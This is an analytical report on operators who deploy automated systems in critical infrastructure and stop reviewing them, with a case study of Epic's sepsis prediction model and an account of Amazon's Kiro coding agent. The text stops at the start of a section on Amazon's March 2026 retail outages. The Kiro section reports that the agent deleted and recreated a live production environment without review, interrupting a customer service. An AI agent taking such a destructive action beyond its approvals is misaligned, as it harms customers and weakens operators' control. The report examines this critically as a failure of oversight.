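# Set-and-forget adoption of AI in critical infrastructure: when operators deploy automated systems and stop reviewing them

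## What set-and-forget adoption means in infrastructure

Set-and-forget adoption means putting an automated system into use with no working arrangement for re-checking it. In infrastructure, the system might be a model that forecasts electricity demand, software that warns hospital staff that a patient is deteriorating, or a program that places orders on a stock exchange. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the infrastructure and uses the system, tests it or relies on the vendor's tests. Then the system goes live and people turn to other work. It may run for months or years without trouble, but it can also stop doing its job while still producing output, and people will discover this only if they check.

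Such an operator lacks continuing review, which means repeated checks, with a named owner and power to act, that a system in use still does its job safely. The owner and the power matter as much as the checks. A dashboard that everyone can see but nobody is responsible for does not qualify, and neither does an analyst who spots a fault but cannot get the system switched off. Ownership can be hard to establish. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with US officials, researchers and companies from five infrastructure sectors, where one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives pass around the C-suite.

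### Which systems count

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health and safety. That definition is still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The official list, *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has 16 sectors, including energy, water, dams, nuclear reactors, health care, financial services, transport and information technology. The European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities is similarly broad, covering 11 sectors by the European Parliament's count, including banking, health and digital infrastructure. The subject of this report therefore includes hospitals, stock markets and cloud services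 as well as power grids.

Not every asset in a critical sector is vital. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries to 77,069 between 2003 and 2006, and government inspectors found petting zoos and water parks among them. US policy has since focused more on maintaining functions such as power, connectivity and wastewater treatment, and less on listing assets to protect. The functional view is more useful for automated systems because it helps operators work out what would happen to the service if a system's output were wrong for a week and nobody noticed.

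Operational technology (OT) is a narrower term. The US standards institute NIST defines it as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment", or that manage devices that do. CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) adopt this definition in their joint guidance of December 2025. OT includes industrial control, building management and fire control systems. It covers a hospital's ventilation controls but not its patient-record software, though a fault in either can hurt a patient.

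### What AI does there in 2026

Most AI in infrastructure is machine learning, which fits a statistical pattern to past data and applies it to new data. Large language models, which generate text in response to a request, came later, followed by agents, which take actions as well as giving answers. In 2024 Crichton and colleagues found that operators had used predictive tools for years, with some security applications going back to the 1990s, but found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). A survey of uses by CISA and ASD's ACSC still shows roughly the same division, with predictive models close to the equipment, from local controllers up to site-wide supervision, and language models typically in the business offices, perhaps using data exported from the plant.

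Demand forecasting is one of the most established uses of AI in power grids. A model uses past demand, weather and the calendar to estimate how much electricity customers will want in the coming hours, and staff schedule power stations based on that estimate. *Why generative AI is good for grids* (Paul, 2026) describes neural networks as already standard for this job. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers forecasting alongside tools that give control-room staff real-time recommendations. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

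Operators also use AI daily for inspection and predictive maintenance. New York State Electric & Gas surveys more than 45,000 miles of overhead line with drones, vehicles and image-recognition software that identifies equipment likely to fail, according to Asianet Newsable's *Data Centre Boom Puts Pressure on Power Grids, AI Offers Solutions*. At India's Tata Power, pattern-recognition software alerts engineers to developing faults weeks or months before a breakdown, according to ITWeb's *Why ROI in the age of electricity relies on three Rs*. The New York account relays a vendor's report, so it is better evidence that the tools are in use than that they work as well as claimed.

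Alarm triage means sorting the alarms that reach a control room so that staff see the important ones. Staff need this because even regular weather can set off large numbers of alarms, according to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR. The newer tools are mostly still on trial. PNNL, another national laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services on AI that would triage information for grid staff during storms and attacks. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a programme of development and testing in the laboratory's operations centre.

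In direct control, the software acts without waiting for a person. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings by itself. In RAND's simulation of one bitterly cold week in Europe, such systems more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Real applications of this kind are starting to come into use.

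Genie is the best-known language-model assistant in a control room. The vendor OATI built it with California's grid operator to streamline the handling of power-line and plant outages. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI trained it on the operator's past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. An interviewee told Latitude Media that "we're not really doing predictions here", whereas Asianet Newsable describes a system designed to identify potential problems before outages spread. Both accounts present Genie as an experiment. The difference between them suggests that it can be hard to tell from outside what an AI system in a control room does.

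AI agents that make changes to systems themselves are the least established use of AI in physical infrastructure. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that some early adopters are exploring them in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such sites, and so has a commercial interest in raising concern, but "exploring" is a modest claim. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations. Adoption is further along in cloud computing, because an agent there can edit the software behind a service without touching any machinery. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing* that adoption across US infrastructure is already outpacing the safeguards.

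### How a system gets worse when nobody alters it

An automated system that passed its tests in March may fail them in November. Operators may not expect this, because software does not wear out as a pump does, in ways an engineer can hear or measure. A system can stop passing its tests in at least five ways, which a hypothetical utility can illustrate.

**The input data change.** The utility trains an inspection model on photographs of wooden poles and later starts putting up composite ones. The training data include no cracked composite poles, so the model's scores for composite poles are close to guesswork, though they appear as certain as before. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe model drift as a fall in accuracy that happens because new data differ from the training data. Paul similarly reports that unexpected load profiles and extreme events degrade demand forecasting models.

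**The relation between inputs and outcomes changes.** Hot, bright afternoons bring heavy demand on the utility's network until thousands of households install rooftop solar panels. The same weather then brings much lighter demand, even though every input to the forecasting model still looks ordinary.

Input drift and concept drift are the two kinds of drift in the strict sense, in which a model performs worse because the world or its input data have changed since its developers built it. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, input drift is a change in P(X), how often each sort of input turns up, and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), how likely each outcome is given the input. Staff can detect input drift by comparing this month's data with the training data, without waiting to see whether the model was right. To detect concept drift, they need the ground truth, meaning what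 actually happened, and that can take time to learn. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional maintenance system that must predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its owner would have to wait up to a month to score each warning. If staff replace the part as soon as the warning arrives, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

**A sensor or software dependency fails.** For example, a temperature sensor gets stuck at 18 degrees and keeps reporting that value through a heatwave. The forecasting model still works correctly, but its input is wrong. Older automation is as vulnerable to this fault as AI is.

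Staff can come to trust an automated system too little or too much. Suppose a water utility has a leak detector that catches 90 of every 100 leaking pipe sections and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 sound ones. If 5 percent of sections leak, about half of its alerts are correct. The utility then replaces its worst pipes, and only 1 percent of sections leak. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but now only about 15 percent of its alerts are correct, and crews who keep digging up sound pipe will start to ignore it. That is why CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to know how a system's false alarms compare with the base rate of real faults. Staff who trust a system too much may miss the faults it misses, and they can lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

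A vendor can change an AI system that the operator has left alone. For example, a vendor might replace the model behind a utility's leak detector overnight, doubling the number of alerts. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. An operator may not know that it owns such a model, let alone that the model has changed.

Other organisations' choices can matter too. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, increasing the number of grid operators that had AI. According to RAND's summary, overall performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected actions of those with it. This result comes from a model and has not been confirmed on a real grid. If it holds, though, an operator's system could become less suitable because a neighbour bought AI, and the operator's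 own change log would not show that purchase.

### Four questions to put to every case

"The AI failed and nobody was watching" is often too simple an explanation for an accident, though an easy one to give. Four questions help to test it.

1. **Was the system in operational use?** Pilots and laboratory trials do not count, because the people running them are normally watching. Crichton and colleagues often could not tell whether a reported use was running, planned or merely feasible, so this needs evidence and not just a press release.

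2. **Did the system or its surroundings change, or had nobody ever shown that it worked there?** A model can be poor from its first day at a site because its vendor developed it on other people's data. Drift is then the wrong diagnosis, and what the operator missed was local validation, a test on its own data before relying on the system.

3. **Was there a working review?** A policy document is weak evidence of one. Better evidence would be a record of checks, a person responsible for them, and at least one occasion when a check led to a change. The records themselves may be missing: one expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

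4. **What followed?** The result may be deaths, lost money, a blackout, wasted staff time or nothing visible at all. It also has to be plausible that a review would have caught the fault in time. If a system fails within minutes of going live, a quarterly review is no remedy, and the case is really about testing before release or a fast way to switch the thing off.

Review of an automated system can fail in three ways. Some operators never checked the system; they took the vendor's word and collected no results of their own. Others checked once, usually before going live, and treated the result as permanent. Both clearly fit the definition of set-and-forget adoption. The third case is harder to classify. The operator monitored the system and found a problem, but nobody acted, so the review didn't work because it lacked an owner or the power to act. Each failure needs a different remedy. An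 operator that never checked needs data and a test. One that checked once needs a schedule and a rule for retesting after changes. One that found a problem and did nothing needs someone with the authority and the duty to stop the system, and more monitoring alone would not help.

### Why failures of older automation count as evidence

Public investigations of AI failures in control rooms are scarce. Older automation is much better documented, because some of its failures were large enough that regulators and official inquiries reconstructed them in detail. Two examples are Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 and the North American blackout of 2003, neither of which involved machine learning.

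They can be included because set-and-forget adoption describes how organisations behave. The same questions arise for a fixed rule as for a neural network: who owns the system after launch, who would notice if it went wrong, and who may switch it off. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their advice for machine learning, language models and agents, but add that operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models and logic-based automation.

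The technical lessons carry over less well. Conventional automation follows written rules that other programmers can read, and it normally gives the same output for the same input, so investigators can often trace a failure to a particular line or setting. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from training data, so it has no such line to find, and it can lose accuracy gradually while every component works as designed. Engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same request may get different answers. A fixed rule can also become outdated, such as an alarm threshold that no longer suits the plant, but investigators can still read it.

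Operators who failed to check simple systems will not necessarily do worse with complicated ones. A demand forecast can be compared with actual demand every hour, which makes it far easier to check than a conventional safety device that sits idle for years. How soon operators can compare a system's output with actual results may matter more than whether the system counts as AI. Investigated disasters can show how a review breaks down but not how often it happens, because inquiries follow spectacular failures and seldom quiet ones.

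## The Epic sepsis model in US hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can cause organ failure. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. But its signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes, so doctors often cannot be sure until later that a patient has sepsis. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want software that warns them early.

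Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a simple form of AI. Its vendor, Epic Systems, makes the electronic patient record systems that much of US health care uses. Dutta and colleagues call the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Several research teams have tested it in working hospitals.

### From patient record to alert

Epic released the first version in 2018, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a penalized logistic regression. The software takes facts from the patient's record, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

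risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient, and each b is a weight that Epic estimated from data on past patients. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. In this version, the weights were the same at every hospital and stayed the same even if a hospital's patients changed.

The software recalculates the score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who led the University of Michigan's committee on clinical AI, explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the threshold at which the medical team gets an alert and decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics. Michigan used 6 for its inpatients, and many other hospitals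 used 5 or 6.

The model spread easily because it came with software that hospitals already had, so they did not need to find a new vendor or connect a new source of data. Epic included the model in its record platform, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In 2021 about 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and hundreds of hospitals had implemented the model.

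Hospitals had little independent evidence of how well the model worked. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. But the model was proprietary, and outside researchers complained that they could not see inside it. Epic replied that its customers had "complete transparency". Even if they did, a hospital that knew how Epic built the model would still not know how it performed on the hospital's own patients.

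### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, testing it on patients whose data the developer had not used. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations, or 6.6 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare.

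Epic's developers had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and had treated the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, as the onset. The Michigan team instead used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is of little use by then.

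Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which captures how well a model ranks patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting a tie as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases the model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold.

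Epic's own figures for the AUC ran from 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63.

With the threshold at 6, the model caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases but still produced alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. Of the patients it flagged, only 12 percent had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate eight people to find one case.

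### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that a hospital should do before going live. It said they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team trying to catch more possible cases, but that attending doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms.

This objection is weak. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, as Jercich notes, and was commonly used elsewhere. Raising it would cut false alarms but could not catch any of the missed cases, because a patient whose score stays below 6 also stays below 8. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

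A later study comparing Epic's model with older scoring methods also found weaknesses. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* reports that researchers found the model more accurate than the alternatives at higher thresholds, but slower and more likely to miss cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* quotes an Epic spokesperson agreeing that a threshold several points above the usual one would make alerts less timely.

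Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients, about 7 percent of the sepsis cases, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Catching them could have been valuable, but the model flagged roughly 6,900 hospitalisations in all, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly a nurse can rule out sepsis and what else the nurse would have been doing.

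The disagreement over definitions is harder to settle. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The definition clearly affects how well the model scores. Dutta and colleagues cite another team that used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and got an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, at the top of Epic's range.

A hospital wants to find patients with sepsis whom its doctors have not yet recognised, but Epic's definition of onset was poorly suited to measuring that. If onset is the moment a doctor acts, a prediction counts as correct when it matches the doctor's judgement. Wong and colleagues add that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the patient's score.

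Michigan researchers later tested for this problem by using only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability seems to have come from clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

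### Why most alerts were wrong

An alert that is right only 12 percent of the time sounds like the product of a broken model, but the rarity of sepsis accounts for much of it, as with the water utility's leak detector once fewer pipes leaked. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, depends on how common the condition is (prevalence), the share of real cases that the model catches (sensitivity) and the share of unaffected patients that it leaves alone (specificity):

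PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At Michigan the prevalence of sepsis was 6.6 percent and the model's sensitivity was 33 percent. The model flagged 18 percent of all patients, so its specificity must have been about 83 percent. The table applies those rates to 10,000 hospitalisations, then halves the prevalence while keeping sensitivity and specificity the same.

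| Per 10,000 hospitalisations | Prevalence 6.6% | Prevalence 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 660 | 330 |
| Correct alerts (33% of them) | 218 | 109 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,340 | 9,670 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 1,588 | 1,644 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12% | 6% |

Staff at the second hospital would have to evaluate 16 patients to find one case of sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot assume that another hospital's PPV applies to its own patients.

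Hospitals also accept some false alarms because missing a case can be fatal. A score of 6 is supposed to mean a 6 percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours, so even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would raise false alarms for most patients who just reached that threshold. The Michigan result was bad because the model produced many false alarms and still missed most of the cases.

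Error rates also change between hospitals. The original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a study of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7 percent of cases with a positive predictive value of 7.6 percent. The median lead time was zero minutes, so at least half the correct alerts gave no advance warning.

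### The first wave of COVID-19

The pandemic then changed who was in hospital within a few weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts across four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. It compared a week of data from three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with a week from three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

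The drop in healthier patients explains part of this. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14 percent of the remaining patients. That leaves about 410 extra alerts a day. Some must reflect the arrival of very sick people, and some may have been false alarms from a model Epic built before COVID-19. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many were false.

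Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the hospital switched the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts caused by a change in the hospital's patients. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* adds that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed, and that the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI made the decision.

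Both kinds of drift were therefore plausible. The mix of patients had changed (input drift), and a fever had become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis (concept drift). Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) also describes an analysis by the news outlet STAT, which found that the model's predictive value fell significantly over time and linked the fall to the pandemic. This evidence is second-hand, but unlike the alert count, it concerns the model's accuracy.

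Michigan did not need to settle the cause before acting. Nurses reported that the alerts had become unworkable, and a committee had the power to stop them. That is continuing review in the sense used here, at least for this fault, but it depended on the fault being one that nurses could notice. If the pandemic had made the model flag too few patients, nurses would have seen fewer alerts, and complaints would have been much less likely.

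### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that doctors from leading health care organisations helped it choose the definition. A hospital can now fit the model to data from its own past patients before using it.

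The new version outperformed the old in two studies. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in a safety-net hospital's emergency department, where the new version had an AUC of 0.90 and the old 0.77. Currey and Tarabichi then joined a larger study by Wong and colleagues, published in February 2026, which covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems.

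The four systems' results with the new version still differed considerably. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | Threshold needed | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
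| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, and no message would have warned staff that the setting was wrong. MetroHealth's alerts were correct more often than Michigan's, even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, because the model wrongly flagged far fewer of its patients. So prevalence alone does not predict how well a model will perform at a new site.

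These figures leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises that the scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases catches about 42 percent of all cases.

PPV also depends on the time allowed between an alert and the onset of sepsis. In the table, an alert counts as correct if sepsis followed at any point in the stay. If sepsis had to follow within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

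Dutta and colleagues published another test of the model in April 2026, covering 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's quality reporting and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 percent of Sepsis-3 cases, and 11 percent of its alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts did not exceed 50 percent at any threshold.

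They also repeated the test on which the original version had done poorly. Performance barely changed when they kept only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, another common sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. The revised model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

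Later results are similar. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 validation on 31,951 hospitalisations, found that the revised model had an AUC of 0.86 and produced about six false alerts for every correct one. Epic no longer resists the main criticism. Its spokesperson told Vaidya, who reported on a review of Epic's prediction tools in April 2026, that local validation and customisation are consistent with its guidance to customers.

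### How acting on alerts distorts the next measurement

Once staff respond to a model's alerts, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case if the record shows both organ dysfunction and suspected infection, and a doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics are taken as the sign of suspicion. An alert can prompt those orders, which later count as evidence that the alert was correct.

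Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 are developing sepsis. If nobody saw the alerts, an evaluation would find a PPV of 20 percent. Now suppose staff do see them:

- Ten of the other 80 patients have failing kidneys for an unrelated reason. Their doctors order cultures and several doses of antibiotics to be safe, so the records show ten extra cases of sepsis.
- Five of the 20 get antibiotics so early that their organs never fail. They don't meet the definition, and their alerts go down as false alarms.

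The records now show 25 correct alerts. The precautionary treatment made the model look better than it was, and the successful treatment made it look worse. With other numbers, the total could be below 20, and an evaluator who saw only the records could not tell how large either effect was.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated their results, because the new model's alerts were live while they collected data. They give two reasons to think the problem is small. Recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, and the hospitals had only replaced one alerting model with another. These reasons are only partly reassuring, because the old model's alerts could already have affected the historical rates, and the two effects could cancel out. The old model's alerts may also have influenced the past data that each hospital used to fit the new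 model.

The cleanest solution is a silent trial, in which the model scores patients but staff cannot see the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one for almost six months before Mass General Brigham decided whether to use the model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital can also ask doctors to review a sample of records by hand, so that it doesn't rely on orders alone. This takes much longer, and the reviewers can still see how colleagues treated the patient. Testing before launch is therefore especially valuable, because some of what it measures is very hard to measure afterwards.

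### How far this was set-and-forget adoption

Hospitals used the model operationally on a very large scale. The main fault was the lack of local validation. The model probably never worked well on the Michigan patients by the standard that mattered to them. Drift cannot explain the result there, because the data end in October 2019, before the pandemic and less than two years after Epic released the model. COVID-19 later caused drift as well, so a hospital that had tested the model in 2019 would still have needed to test it again in April 2020.

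It is harder to establish how many hospitals had a working review process. Wong and colleagues write, based on national survey data, that health systems commonly introduce such tools without internal validation. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, about three years after its replacement came out and four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it and found it adequate, which is plausible given its AUC of 0.84 at one of the four sites. Others may have lacked the staff time to switch. But it is unlikely that all of them had tested it.

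Even Michigan's record is mixed. All four hospital systems in the 2026 study used the original model's alerts until they switched to the new one, which Michigan did in November 2024. So Michigan must have turned the alerts back on at some point after the pause, although its own researchers had published an AUC of 0.63 for the model. Wong and colleagues do not explain why. The hospital may have had good reasons, such as the lack of a better alternative. But it took years to replace a model that ranked patients poorly, although it had reacted within weeks when there were too many alerts.

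The harm to patients is unknown. Doctors could still recognise cases the model missed, and none of these validations measured how many patients suffered because doctors relied on the software. One before-and-after study found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after alerts began, though Dutta and colleagues warn that it was open to serious bias. The clearer problems are the demands on staff time and attention, and the false assurance of a warning system that missed two cases in three.

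A review could have found the problem early. The Michigan team used ten months of scores and records, the kind of data any hospital running the model would have. The same approach should work for AI in other infrastructure if the operator can find out what actually happened. Hospitals learn a patient's outcome within days, but people disagree about what counts as sepsis.

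## AI coding agents in Amazon's operations, 2025–2026

The Epic model only gave warnings, and a doctor still decided how to respond. Some of the AI agents that Amazon's engineers use can change live systems themselves, and their mistakes may show within hours. This evidence concerns AI rather than older automation, but most of it comes from Amazon or from journalists' unnamed sources and leaked documents.

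### What a coding agent can do to a live service

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write software. Given a goal such as fixing an error, it reads files, proposes a change, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. Amazon launched one called Kiro in July 2025, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS.

The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent confined to an engineer's laptop can spoil a draft that nobody else is using, but one with permissions on "production" systems, the live ones that customers depend on, can alter or delete them directly. Such an agent is helping to run the service, although its owners may still think of it as a tool for writing software. It needs the same kind of supervision as the staff who restart servers.

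Amazon Web Services (AWS) counts as infrastructure because other organisations rent its computing power, storage and databases, and its outages disrupt them. An outage on 20 October 2025 lasted about 15 hours and disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple and McDonald's, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). Zoom and the payment app Venmo were also affected, according to CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025).

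PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* attributes that outage to an error in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. AI coding tools did not cause it. The outage indicates how much depends on AWS. The Kiro incident two months later was far smaller.

### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to GeekWire's account of the report, engineers had allowed the coding agent Kiro to make changes, and it determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

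An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. Deleting one and rebuilding it from a template can be a sensible way to clear a fault in a test copy, where an outage doesn't affect customers, but in production customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon replied in a blog post that the event was "extremely limited". It affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a spokesperson who said it was in one of two regions in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The post called the event brief but gave no duration. The harm was small even if the event lasted the reported 13 hours.

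The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Something probably did go wrong, but too little is public to say what the tool did or whether it mattered.

### User error or AI error

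Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", specifically a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) describes a precedent from 2017, when a typing error took down services at AWS's data centre in Northern Virginia. That outage affected far more companies than the one in December.

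Press coverage focuses more on the lack of supervision. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". TechRadar adds that the AI's output did not get the approval that human workers' changes usually get.

The role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent then deleted it. Cost Explorer went down only because both were true, so these accounts are more compatible than Amazon and the newspaper made them seem. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But an engineer who knows that customers are using a system will rarely delete it to fix a fault, so a permission that was fairly safe for a person may be unsafe for an agent.

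It is also unclear what happened to Kiro's own safeguard. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes AWS as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. If the safeguard was working, someone had either switched the requests off or approved the deletion. An engineer who has approved many harmless requests might approve the next one without reading it.

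Both Amazon and the employees have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon uses Kiro and also sells it to AWS customers, so it has an incentive to blame a setting rather than the product. The employees spoke anonymously during a period of large job cuts. According to The Decoder, Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the outage. That document and the logs behind it could settle most of the dispute.

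| Evidence | Would favour Amazon's account | Would favour the press account |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's requests and actions | An engineer asked for the deletion, or read the request and approved it | The agent selected deletion and nobody reviewed it |
| History of the role's permissions | Someone set them too broadly by mistake, for reasons unrelated to Kiro | Engineers set them broadly so that Kiro could work unattended |
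| Approval rules in force that day | Changes made by hand could also go through unreviewed | Changes made by hand needed a second person, and Kiro's did not |
| Failures per thousand changes, for similar work | About the same with and without agents | Higher with agents |

The last row matters most for policy. One incident is not enough to establish whether agents are more dangerous than people, but Amazon is one of the few organisations with enough data to find out.

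After the interruption, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Such review was therefore evidently not mandatory before December, at least for the kind of access that Kiro had.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop is less clearly critical infrastructure than AWS, because customers can usually buy things elsewhere, but more is known about the shop's outages.

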